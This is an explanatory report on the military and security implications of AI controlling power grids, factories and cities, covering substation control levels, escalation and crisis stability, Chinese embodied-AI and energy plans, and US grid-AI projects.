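# Military and security implications of AI systems that control physical infrastructure

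## What does it mean for AI to control infrastructure, and why does it matter in war?

Power grids, waterworks, railways, ports and factories run on computers that measure a physical process and adjust it. Engineers have mostly written the rules for these computers by hand. Companies and governments now plan to hand part of the work to artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data, and some want AI general enough to run many kinds of machine at once. Armed forces, meanwhile, are putting AI into the systems commanders use to follow a battle and give orders. The two developments are connected because armies depend on civilian electricity, transport and industry, which makes these tempting targets. Security analysts ask whether putting AI in charge of physical systems makes war more likely or harder to stop, and how it affects nuclear deterrence.

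Much of the argument concerns critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity, water, transport and communications whose failure would endanger a society.

### AI with a body

Embodied AI, also called physical AI, senses and acts through a robot, vehicle, drone or other machine. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the Chinese researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He's definition of it as "an intelligent system that perceives and acts based on the physical body". Such a system gathers information, decides and acts by interacting with its surroundings, and adapts to them. Chinese authors also include agents that act inside a simulation.

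The body can be any size. The study's examples range from household appliances to a "large social simulator" in Wuhan, which the Chinese government hopes to use to improve production and reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive tasks. Embodied AI can also be narrow, like a warehouse robot that can only stack boxes.

Lu and Wang's definition leaves open how much authority the AI has, which matters more for security than its physical form. At an electricity substation, where transformers and switches pass power between lines of different voltage, a model might read a transformer's temperature and recommend a repair, leaving an engineer to decide whether to send a crew. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency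 and eight partner agencies, classes such systems as "passive". An "active" system influences control directly, for example by opening a switch or changing a voltage setting itself. The agencies urge caution with active systems because trouble can grow before the operators notice it.

Having one general system coordinate many machines is a bigger step again. Hannas and colleagues describe a car factory where mobile robots build a sports car, then an SUV, then a light truck, and share what they learn with each other and with a central AI "line director". The equivalent on a grid would be a single AI that controls hundreds of substations and the wind farms and batteries between them. A mistake by this coordinator, or an intruder who took it over, could affect every site within the same minute, whereas a mistake by the maintenance model goes to one engineer.

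An AI meant only to advise can also end up in control, without anyone deciding that it should, if its operator approves every recommendation unread. The CISA guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and may miss a hazard because the AI missed it.

### Up the levels of a substation

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, as distinct from office computing. Engineers usually map it with the Purdue model, which Theodore J. Williams and a consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. The model sorts equipment into levels numbered 0 to 5 by how close each device is to the physical process. Dolezilek, Gammel and Fernandes (2019) recount in *Complete IEC 61850 Protection and Control System Cybersecurity Is So Much More* that the original research aimed to make factories cheaper and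 more efficient and did not address security. Others later turned the model into a plan for defending industrial networks.

A substation that connects a wind or solar farm to the grid is a useful example. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber-incident teams, describes how one works in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Power arrives from the turbines or panels, a transformer raises its voltage to 110 kilovolts, and it leaves on the distribution grid. Usually nobody works on the site, and the grid operator monitors and controls it remotely.

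**Level 0** is the equipment that touches the electricity. Measurement transformers scale the line's current and voltage down to values an instrument can read. Circuit breakers are switches strong enough to interrupt the current.

**Level 1** holds the controllers. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that directly runs equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. A remote terminal unit does a similar job and also links the site to a distant control room. A protection relay watches for faults and isolates them. All of them take part in what the US standards agency NIST, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), calls a control loop:

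- A sensor measures some physical property and sends the value to a controller.
- The controller compares the value with a target, the "set point", and works out a correction.
- An actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a breaker, carries the correction out, which changes what the sensor measures next.

If a tree falls on a power line, the current jumps, the relay detects a short circuit, and the breaker opens before the fault can wreck the transformer. Dolezilek and colleagues cite an industry standard that gives protection signals less than 3 milliseconds to arrive, and a worst case of 20 milliseconds for the whole exchange of signals. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a flash of light. NIST accepts that automated controllers may be necessary where people cannot reliably keep up.

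Machines that act without human approval are an old and ordinary part of the grid. The CISA guidance defines AI broadly enough to include their hand-written controller logic, which it places under "non-machine-learning-based AI", although its advice concentrates on systems that learn. Learned models are harder to predict than hand-written rules. An engineer wrote the relay's rule and can test it against every fault on a list. A learned model may handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can be hard to reconstruct why it produced a particular output, and its accuracy can drift as conditions move away from its training data.

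At **level 2**, people are involved again. A technician in the substation uses a screen, called the human-machine interface, to see the state of the equipment and change settings. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software does this remotely, collecting readings from many sites and sending commands back. **Level 3** covers supervision of a whole site or region, including the archive of past measurements. A grid operator's control room spans both levels, since CISA lists SCADA at level 2 and region-wide monitoring at level 3, and NIST acknowledges that the levels overlap in real installations. Control is much slower at these levels than at the lower ones. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre requests data from field devices every 5 or every 60 seconds.

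**Levels 4 and 5** are the business networks, where the company plans maintenance, tracks demand and runs its offices. Companies already use predictive models for some tasks at the lower levels, but they use language models mostly in the business networks.

The levels matter because defenders restrict traffic between them. NIST advises firewall rules that stop a level 4 device from communicating directly with anything at levels 0, 1 or 2. Some sites go further and install a one-way gateway that lets data out but not in. A general AI that coordinates a whole grid conflicts with this separation because it needs business forecasts from the top levels, measurements from the bottom levels, and a path for sending commands back down. The CISA guidance favours designs that push data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the control network. This works well for an AI that only gives advice,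 but it is not sufficient for one whose purpose is to send commands.

### Command and control

Military command and control (C2) consists of the people, procedures and systems through which commanders learn what is happening, decide and give orders. It works as a cycle in which radars, satellites, drones and patrols observe, a commander and staff decide, units act, and observation of the results begins the next round. The best-known version is US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "observe, orient, decide, act". Much military thinking since then has held that the side that completes the cycle faster gains an advantage.

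Military command resembles a control loop in that both use sensors to gather information and then act on the world. The resemblance is limited because a commander's aims change and the enemy hides, lies and adapts, while a relay has a fixed set point and responds to faults that involve no deception.

AI systems in this cycle differ in how much control a human keeps. A system with a human *in the loop* needs a person to approve each action, while one with a human *on the loop* acts unless a person stops it. For weapons, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the US definitions, which depend on who selects the target. A weapon is "in the loop", or semi-autonomous, if it engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch. Operators of an "on the loop" weapon can monitor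 it and halt an attack. A weapon that selects and engages targets with no further human intervention is "out of the loop", and US policy as of March 2026 does not prohibit such weapons.

The Pentagon directive that these definitions come from does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not apply to an AI that opens an enemy's circuit breakers through a computer network, or to one that runs the power supply of a domestic military base.

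*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, describes US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates a shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and a shorter "sensor to shooter cycle". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

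Whether a human on the loop provides any protection depends largely on time. The person has to notice a problem, understand it, and get a stop command through before the harm happens. In the substation example, suppose the AI sends a bad command just after the control room has collected its readings. If the readings refresh every 60 seconds and the command ruins a transformer in 40, the operator who is nominally supervising sees the first sign of trouble 20 seconds too late. A human in the loop would have had a chance to refuse the command, though a hurried person who trusts the machine may well approve it.

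### Escalation and stability

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as greater violence, the use of new kinds of weapons, or spread to new territory or more countries. Analysts classify it by what the people responsible intended. Suppose two countries are in a crisis and one substation supplies electricity to a naval port.

Escalation is *deliberate* if Country A cuts the power to raise the stakes and show that it will go further. It is *inadvertent* if A intends the blackout but doesn't realize how serious Country B will consider it. For example, A may mean only a limited blow against the port, without knowing that the same substation powers a radar that warns B of missile attack. When the radar goes dark, B concludes that a far larger strike is coming. Escalation is *accidental* if nobody in A chose to black out the port, perhaps because malicious software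 spread beyond its intended target or a faulty AI sent the command.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation have different remedies. Threats of retaliation can discourage a deliberate act but not prevent a software fault. Inadvertent escalation calls for better knowledge of what the other side regards as off limits, and accidental escalation calls for better engineering. But in the first minutes, B's officers can't tell which kind they are facing, because they see the same dead screens in all three cases.

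Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for arms in peacetime. The part about crises, *crisis stability*, lends itself to a small calculation. Let striking first cost a country F, let being struck first cost it S, and let continued peace cost nothing. If the country puts the chance of an enemy strike at p, then waiting costs it p × S on average. Striking first looks better once

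p > F / S.

With F at 60 and S at 100, the country waits unless it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. Suppose both sides come to rely on tightly connected, automated infrastructure, and a surprise attack on it would cripple the victim's ability to respond. Being struck first becomes worse (say S = 120), and striking first becomes safer (F = 40). The threshold falls to about 33%, although neither country has become more aggressive. Weapons that can survive a first strike and retaliate raise the threshold, because they raise F. These numbers are invented, and real leaders have options besides striking and waiting, but analysts worry about the same mechanism, in which fear of being struck first can start a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

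*Arms-race stability* concerns the years between crises. It holds when neither side expects to gain much by building up faster than the other. If governments come to believe that the first country with capable military AI will keep a lasting lead, this stability weakens, and they become less willing to take the time to test systems before fielding them.

### How civilian infrastructure enters a war

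Armed forces depend on civilian infrastructure. Bases draw power and water from civilian networks, troops and ammunition travel by rail and through commercial ports, and mobilisation for a long war needs factories that can raise production. Many of these systems are privately owned, so a general may rely on AI that a power company chose without military input. Failures also spread between systems. NIST describes a case in which a power grid loses the radio network that carries its monitoring data, which forces a large generator offline. A transmission substation then loses power, and the imbalance sets off blackouts that reach refineries, water treatment and pipelines. Failures like these can affect the military even when no military site is attacked.

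Infrastructure can also be the target of an attack. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms through the substations that connect them to the grid. They also struck a manufacturer and a heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska judged that the attackers' only aim was destruction. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) identified a second heat and power plant targeted that month. The damage was limited. Grid operators lost contact with the wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating, and CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even without all 30. The farms did not depend on constant central instructions to generate power. Sites that needed continuous instructions from a central AI would be less able to keep running through such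 an attack.

Finally, a state can put civilian machines and data to military use. A factory whose robots switch from sports cars to trucks might switch to army vehicles with less retooling than a conventional plant. Hannas and colleagues describe a Chinese humanoid robot for malls and offices that recognises faces and remembers where it last saw someone, abilities that would also be useful to a security service. The CISA guidance notes that industrial measurements such as voltage and flow can reveal what an organisation is doing. The load on the substation outside a military base, for example, could show that activity there is increasing. These uses can put civilians at risk. Under the laws of war, an object that contributes effectively to military action can become a lawful target if destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and a power line that meets this test may also supply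 a hospital's heating.

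## What do companies and governments plan to connect to general AI?

Chinese authorities have published detailed plans, many with dates, for connecting AI to robots, factories, power grids and cities. In some plans, physical machines are a route to AGI. Others have more ordinary aims, such as steadier electricity and fewer miners underground. In the United States, companies have taken most of the initiative.

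### The robot plans

In May 2023, when there was still little to connect to general AI, Beijing's city government published measures to promote it. Hannas and colleagues note that the measures named "embodied intelligence" as one of the new paths to explore.

The city of Beijing's plan for 2025–2027, released in February 2025, is more industrial. The city wants to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots, develop more than 100 key technologies and build up a local industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). Its engineers are to develop a large model as the robot's "brain", a "cerebellum" for skills and movement, and Chinese-made chips to run them. The robots would go first into research, education, industry and commerce. Hannas and colleagues do not list AGI among the plan's targets.

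*Embodied AI*, a paper by Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how Beijing also has a 100 billion yuan fund to invest in AI and robotics over fifteen years. The figure in the city's plan is the same, but it is the size the city hopes its industry will reach.

According to *Embodied AI*, a report by Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) for the German think tank MERICS, China produced about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, roughly 90% of the world's total, and makes over half a million conventional industrial robots a year. Finding useful work for humanoids is harder than making them. As of April 2026 they cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, and the founder of UBTech, a leading maker, called them half as efficient as people. The report cites an estimate that a Chinese factory worker costs 80,000 yuan a year. A 400,000-yuan robot that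 does half of one worker's job therefore saves 40,000 yuan a year and takes ten years to pay for itself, before repairs and electricity. If it can work three shifts a day, that falls to a little over three years, still longer than the two years the report sets as the threshold for commercial viability.

Shanghai links robots to AGI more openly. In April 2025 the city issued a list of "AGI innovation tasks", and the first item was computing infrastructure for training humanoid robots of different makes. A plan from August 2025 runs to 2028 and focuses on perception, decision-making and motion control. The city's robot district is working on a "three brain" system, in which each robot has one component for movement and another for decisions, and a "cloud brain" coordinates the swarm of robots. The cloud brain would be a small version of the central coordinator described in the previous section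 and would have the same weakness.

A national grading guide published in October 2024 ranks embodied systems by how well they perceive, think, decide, act independently and cope with unfamiliar situations. Its top grade, G5, is AGI. The guide gives developers a common scale, but it doesn't commit anyone to reaching G5.

In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time, and about ten provinces and cities included it or intelligent robots in their own. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe China's method as "pilot first, scale later", in which local governments experiment and the central government spreads what works. The method wastes money when provinces copy each other, as happened with electric cars, but it can turn one city's experiment into national policy within a few years.

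### Power stations, pipelines and the plan to 2030

China's central government wants to connect more than robots to AI. In August 2025 the cabinet, called the State Council (2025), set out an "AI Plus" initiative that covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and foreign cooperation. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and it wants China to become a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

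The percentages are a poor measure of how much AI will control. The State Council counts phones, computers, home appliances and wearable gadgets as smart devices, along with cars and robots, so phone sales could account for much of China's progress toward the targets. Other passages matter more for security. Although the State Council sets no target for AGI, it wants industrial systems that use AI to perceive, decide and act, as well as more automated city operations. It also wants AI in public-safety work, from early warning to "command and decision-making".

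A companion plan for factories, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, would select 1,000 companies as benchmarks for others. (CSET is the Georgetown centre where Hannas and colleagues work.)

China's energy plan is the most concrete. The National Development and Reform Commission (2025), the country's main planning agency, issued it in September 2025 with the National Energy Administration. By 2027, the agencies want at least five specialised large models in use across power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas, and at least ten demonstration projects. They want China's energy AI to be among the best in the world by 2030, but the plan does not mention AGI.

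On the grid itself, the planners mostly cast AI as an adviser. Dispatch is the job of deciding which power stations run, and how hard, so that supply always matches demand. AI would forecast wind, sunshine and consumption, and suggest what to do in an emergency. In the terms that CISA and its partner agencies use, this is passive AI, although the planners also want to explore AI in dispatch control. In other parts of the energy system they want AI to act:

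- A virtual power plant is a group of batteries, car chargers and other flexible devices that one operator runs as if they were a single power station. AI would choose the strategy and generate the commands.
- In industrial parks, software would adjust air conditioning and charging power and decide when equipment starts and stops.
- Nuclear plants would get better automatic start-up and shutdown, including "one-button" operation of whole generating units.
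- Oil and gas pipelines would move to "black screen" control, a Chinese term for automation that normally needs little or no human input.
- In coal mines, cutting machines would make their own decisions at the coalface.

Virtual power plants may pose a more difficult problem than the nuclear item, though they sound less alarming. One car charger draws too little power to matter, but if an operator controls 100,000 of them at 7 kilowatts each, its AI controls 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station. A wrong command that switched them all on together would affect the grid much like suddenly losing that station.

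The planners name "black-box algorithms" as one of the sector's bottlenecks and ask for research on models that engineers can explain. They are less specific about safeguards, and tell local authorities and state companies to "explore" a system of security governance.

China's National Energy Administration invited provinces and state companies to propose pilot projects in November 2025, according to Dialogue Earth's *China seeks scalable AI models to support power sector*. In April 2026, four agencies issued the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (National Development and Reform Commission, 2026). The state company CHN Energy had already announced a model to support decisions on safety, production scheduling, maintenance and power trading, as *CHN Energy launches world's first large-scale AI model for power generation* (Zheng, 2025)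 reports. By July 2026, China's two main grid companies had also introduced large models, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026).

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, sets policy to 2030. It lists embodied AI among the industries of the future and calls for shared environments in which to train robots. It also calls for wider use of AI in power system regulation, disaster relief and public security, and for research into routes to general AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) therefore describes it as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The mention is brief and comes in a passage about algorithms. A list of research projects also includes a general intelligence system modelled on the brain, but neither item has its own deadline. On this evidence, AGI is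 an approved research goal in China, but the numerical targets concern ordinary AI.

### Wuhan's simulated city

Wuhan, an inland centre of manufacturing and universities, has a more ambitious project than any of these. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) traces two efforts there that began separately.

In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced the Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform. Despite its name, the platform's immediate purpose was to bring AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. A computing centre opened that month with a capacity of 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). By September 2024 its capacity had grown to 400 petaflops and it reportedly served 300 companies.

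In November 2022 a group led by Peking University founded an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator", with Wuhan as the test bed. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, believes AI must be embodied to become general. A simulator fits this view because the Chinese definition of embodiment covers virtual agents. Zhu presented version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024, at a forum that brought together the industrial and social projects.

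According to its developers, the simulator collects data on individuals, groups and public services and uses it to build a three-dimensional virtual society of millions of people, each with modelled values. City-wide patterns emerge from these people's interactions. Officials can then test a policy on the virtual city and see its long-term effects. Zhu has mentioned early warning, managing very large cities and monitoring population flows as uses. Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at Zhu's other institute, in Beijing, says it provides "forward-looking decision support".

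Hannas and colleagues think the simulator project has moved from helping industry to "a design for total management", and they expect the government to extend it across China if it succeeds. They may be right about the ambition, since the institute's director has called the simulator a future "operating model" for society. But simulating a city is different from controlling it, and in the statements they quote, the developers don't describe the simulator controlling traffic lights, pumps or circuit breakers.

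Suppose a river is rising and Wuhan has to evacuate several districts. The simulator runs the evacuation a thousand times with different road closures and finds a plan that takes six hours instead of nine. The simulator is an advisory tool if an official reads the plan and orders the closures, but it is controlling the city if it sends the closures straight to signals and barriers. The model may be the same in both cases, so an outsider would have to find out whether the simulator can send commands to equipment and whether a person must approve them first.

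Hangzhou's "City Brain", which the city built with Alibaba, can already send commands. *China's Diverging AI Path*, by the urban scholar Andrew Stokols, describes how the system has taken in images from a network of cameras and adjusted traffic lights across the city since 2016. Other Chinese cities have followed with their own city brains. Connecting a simulator to a city brain would be an obvious next step. Zhu plays down any connection between the two. Hannas and colleagues find the connection hard to ignore, but they offer no evidence that anyone has made it.

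Stokols also describes a test zone in Beijing where roadside equipment helps cars avoid collisions. Radar and cameras on a traffic pole detect a vehicle about 200 metres from the junction. A roadside computer compares its path with those of other vehicles and warns it of a likely collision, and the car brakes by itself. The process takes up to 200 milliseconds, about a human reaction time. Equipping junctions this way is expensive and prevents only rare accidents. A former planner at Baidu, the company that supplies the technology, told Stokols that the arrangement is largely political: the district buys Baidu's roadside systems, and Baidu builds a car factory there. The district also gets the traffic data, which would otherwise stay with the company. Governments may therefore connect AI to infrastructure for reasons that have little to do with how well it works.

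### What the companies want

In a statement that Hannas and colleagues reproduce, Alibaba's chief executive predicts that AI will spread into more physical settings, act in them and get feedback in real time. After enough rounds, it "will self-iterate to achieve intelligence capabilities that surpass humans". Alibaba is in a good position to collect this kind of feedback because it sells its City Brain to other cities. But the prediction depends on skills carrying over from one task to another, and a model that gets better at clearing traffic jams might not get better at anything else.

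Huawei wants other companies to build on its technology. Besides its part in the Wuhan platform, it opened a centre for embodied AI in Shenzhen in November 2024 and a second, for its cloud business, in July 2025. China Unicom, a state-owned telephone company, says it is upgrading its 5G network to support embodied AI. The upgrade would give robots a faster link to whatever coordinates them, but also make them more dependent on the network.

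The American chip company Nvidia sells most of the computing hardware and software that robot makers need. Its "physical AI" range includes a small computer that goes inside the robot, a simulator for training it, a ready-made model that turns images and instructions into movements, and another model that generates virtual worlds for practice. Chang and colleagues find that most of the major Chinese robotics companies use some of these products. UBTech and Unitree, two of China's best-known humanoid makers, were among the first to receive Nvidia's latest robot computer. The US government could use this reliance as leverage over China. US export controls have so far concentrated on chips for data centres, but Chang and colleagues think that could change as robot chips grow more powerful. A serious flaw in Nvidia's software could also affect robots in rival countries at the same time.

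Tesla is developing self-driving cars and a humanoid robot, Optimus. The start-up Figure AI builds humanoids for general use, and Google DeepMind makes models that can control other companies' robots.

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer observe that American interest in embodied AI is mostly private, and Washington's main plans are consistent with this. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for more American manufacturing of drones, self-driving cars and robots, but its discussion of the power grid is mainly about finding enough electricity for data centres. In November 2025 a presidential order launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science. The order also required the department to review which of its laboratories could run AI-directed experiments and manufacturing.

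### Does a body lead to general intelligence?

Supporters of embodiment, which means giving AI a physical body, argue that language models learn from descriptions of the world that people have already filtered and sometimes got wrong. A model can learn that "glass" often appears near "break" without ever dropping a glass. A robot that drops one sees what happens, and its next attempt to hold one tests whether it has learned. Supporters add that the world offers practically endless lessons of this kind, and that one robot can share what it learns with all the others.

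Prominent Chinese scientists accept different versions of this. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has called embodied intelligence the only way for AI to keep developing. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, considers it one of three routes to AGI, along with large models trained on data and emulation of the brain. Pu Muming, a neuroscientist, expects a language model to serve as the robot's brain, which would make the body an addition to language models. Hannas and colleagues see a broad consensus. But several of the people they quote work on embodied AI, so the quotations are better evidence of why China is spending the money than of whether the theory is true.

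The CSET paper is also more cautious than its subtitle, *A Path to AGI*, suggests. According to the paper, it is hard to tell how well Chinese teams transfer skills from simulation to the real world. This is a serious obstacle, because developers do much of their training in simulation, where robots can fall repeatedly without damage. Simulations leave out details such as grease on the floor and the irregular way cables bend, so a skill that works perfectly in simulation may fail in a factory. The paper also leaves open how much of the research will bring AGI closer and how much will simply produce more useful robots. It says that embodiment by itself "will not lead automatically to AGI".

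The robots available by spring 2026 gave the theory little support, though they did not settle the question. Many developers now use "vision-language-action" models, in which a language model interprets camera images and an instruction, and the system converts the result into movements. Chang and colleagues report that Chinese teams were making progress with such models on particular tasks but still lacked a general one. Galbot, for instance, gave its G1 robot separate models for gripping objects, finding its way and working in shops. Humanoид robots struggled with tasks such as assembling cables, and those in impressive videos were usually following a script or controlled by a remote operator.

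Data may be the hardest part. If Beijing's 10,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year, together they will gain 20 million hours of experience. But if most of them spend the year moving the same boxes, most of those hours will add very little new information. Robots also differ so much in hardware and software that one company's data may be of little use to another.

Language models have kept improving without bodies. In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues listed limited reasoning among these models' weaknesses, but that criticism is less convincing now. It is still plausible that a machine has to practise in the physical world to become good at physical work. The Chinese plans rest on the broader claim that a body will also give the machine general intelligence.

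AGI is only one of five goals that Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer attribute to Beijing. The others are economic growth, care and labour for an ageing population, military strength, and influence from supplying other countries with robots. China could achieve most of these goals even if this approach doesn't lead to AGI.

Whether AGI requires embodiment may not matter much for security. A government that believes it does has a reason to connect AI to physical systems early, while the AI is still unreliable, because it expects the AI to improve through contact with the world. If AGI comes from language models instead, it will be able to use the connections that engineers are now building for narrow systems.

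### Military use, stated and inferred

Most of these documents are civilian. The energy plan does not mention the armed forces, and neither do the targets that CSET reports from the Beijing and Shanghai robot plans. The State Council, however, asks for greater ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security", which could cover policing as well as defence.

China's Five-Year Plan calls for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and for better channels through which the military can adopt civilian technology. It also calls for military and civilian standards to be compatible, and for major infrastructure to meet national defence requirements. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, concludes that the plan prioritises the shift towards AI-based warfare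 in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

According to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has described embodied AI machines that would see, hear, touch and even smell, and would change their tactics as a battle develops. Such machines would be harder to stop by electronic warfare. Jamming works against many drones because it cuts the radio link to the operator. A machine that makes its own decisions can carry on without the link, but the operator would then be unable to call it back.

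China's policy of *military-civil fusion* connects the civilian plans with the military one. Under it, the state tries to make civilian research, companies and infrastructure serve defence, and military ones serve civilian purposes. Chang and colleagues write that many robotics firms try to keep their distance from military work, but that the policy may make ties to defence and the police increasingly difficult to avoid. Hefei, which Hannas and colleagues describe as a major hub for military-civil fusion, has about 150 embodied AI companies. In Wuhan, the supercomputing centre is next door to the one that serves the city's businesses. Its fields include national defence.

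Universities provide another sign. Hannas and colleagues counted Chinese papers on embodied AI from January 2022 to September 2025 and ranked the institutions that published them. Two of the top twelve belong to the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with ties to the PLA: Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, with 16 papers, and the Beijing Institute of Technology, with 13. Together they account for 29 of the 199 papers credited to the twelve, or about 15%, while Tsinghua University alone published 43. A university's ties to the PLA also don't show what a paper is for, since a method for gripping fragile objects could help a robot handle either artillery shells or dishes.

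Military money has also funded civilian research in the United States. Hannas and colleagues point out that Zhu Songchun and the Wuhan institute's executive director, Wu Zhiqiang, both received numerous grants from American defence-oriented agencies during their years in the country.

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer infer that success in embodied AI would greatly strengthen China in autonomous warfare and could affect the balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, especially if China exported military versions to countries such as Russia. These effects depend on robots that did not yet exist in November 2025, when the two were writing. The change in infrastructure depends less on breakthroughs, because grid software, pipeline automation and city brains need only the specialised models that Chinese companies are already introducing. The Five-Year Plan also calls for major facilities to be built with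 defence in mind.

Chinese experts cited by Chang and colleagues at MERICS expect the risks from AI to grow sharply once it is connected at scale to systems such as power grids and military infrastructure. In September 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and two universities proposed a roadmap for making embodied AI safe and trustworthy, but Chang and colleagues judge that safety research is falling far behind new capabilities.

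## How much physical infrastructure does AI control now, and under what safety rules?

AI is present at most levels of an industrial control network, but it mostly watches equipment and advises the people who run it. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its eight partner agencies gives examples for each level of the Purdue model:

- At level 0, sensors supply data from which models learn.
- At level 1, some modern PLCs run small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state.
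- At level 2, models search SCADA data for early signs of trouble and alert the operators.
- At level 3, they predict when equipment will need maintenance or recommend what an operator should do.
- At levels 4 and 5, language models and AI agents help with business processes, sometimes using data exported from the control network.

The most general AI on this list therefore has the least direct control over machinery. An AI that coordinated a whole grid would need both that generality and direct control.

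The agencies mix established uses with potential ones, so their list doesn't show how common each use is. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a utility could acquire AI through a routine equipment order without knowing it. The built-in AI may also need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to demand a list of each product's software components, including the AI, and to specify in the contract when they can switch AI features off.

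### From grid models to traffic lights

In November 2026 Duane Verner of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, described a new AI model of the power grid, which Argonne had developed with other national laboratories. MeriTalk reported that in demonstration projects the model did calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. Verner said it helps researchers understand "all the different permutations of a power grid".

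A rough calculation shows why that speed would be useful. Grid operators want to know in advance what will happen if a line or a generator fails. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 single failures to check, but about 50 million pairs. If each check takes a tenth of a second, one computer needs 58 days to get through the pairs. At 4,000 times the speed it needs 21 minutes, so the operator could repeat the whole exercise with each new weather forecast. (Only the factor of 4,000 is Verner's. The rest is invented.)

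That factor measures speed, not accuracy, and errors would matter most in the rare combinations of failures that operators most want to find. A sensible utility might use the fast model to pick out the thousand worst cases, then check those in under two minutes with its slow, trusted software. The model has an advisory role in this arrangement, and nothing in Verner's account suggests that it operates any equipment.

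Sandia National Laboratories has another advisory system, C2E2, which looks for cyber threats in energy networks. ExecutiveGov reports that it cut data preparation time from about two months to a few hours, and that it detects and locates threats with 95% accuracy. The value of that accuracy depends on how rare real threats are. Suppose the system examines 10,000 events a day, one of them is a real attack, and it classifies 95% of both the harmless and the hostile events correctly. It will probably catch the attack, but it will also raise about 500 false alarms. An operator who gets 500 false alarms for each real one will soon stop reading them. The CISA guidance lists false alarms among the risks of AI because they distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns. Under the guidance, operators should compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events.

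AI already has more authority on the roads. Hangzhou's City Brain can change the timing of traffic signals but not what a red light means, and signal controllers usually have a separate safeguard against showing green to two crossing streams of traffic. Of these examples, the collision-avoidance system in Beijing's test zone comes closest to AI acting alone, because the car brakes before anyone could approve it, but its task is very narrow.

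Plans for AI control in factories go well beyond current practice. The scripted humanoid robots that Chang and colleagues describe have little authority that could be misused, and when a robot is operated remotely, a person still makes the decisions.

None of these systems runs a whole grid, city or factory, but they are only examples, and outsiders will find it hard to count the rest. The EU rules summarised in the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* will require public bodies to enter the high-risk AI they use in a public database, with an exception for critical infrastructure. This secrecy makes sense because a list of which waterworks use which AI would help an attacker, but it also means that the public may learn about a deployment only after it goes wrong.

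American laboratories are building places to test AI before utilities depend on it. A Sandia project runs AI inside emulated energy systems under realistic conditions, including cyberattacks, according to ExecutiveGov. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory introduced a second test bed, Mjölnir, in April 2026.

### How a model can drift into breaking something

Drift can cause physical damage without any attacker. The following example is invented, but each step is ordinary.

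An AI controls how much power a wind farm sends through a transformer. Sending more power earns more money but heats the transformer's windings. The AI estimates the temperature at the hottest point, which is difficult to measure directly, and adjusts the flow to keep that estimate at 98°C.

The AI learned from three years of data in which the transformer rarely ran at full load for more than an hour or two. After the owner adds ten turbines, the transformer runs near full load until morning on windy nights. The oil around the windings takes hours to heat up, and the AI has seen almost no runs this long, so it underestimates the temperature. When it calculates 98°C, the real temperature is 110°C.

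The operator's screen shows 98°C all night because the AI keeps adjusting the flow until its own temperature estimate is 98°C. The more closely the AI holds its estimate to that value, the healthier the transformer looks.

Engineers commonly assume that the paper insulation in a transformer ages twice as fast for every 6°C of extra heat. If T is the real temperature, the rate of ageing compared with normal is

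2^((T − 98) / 6).

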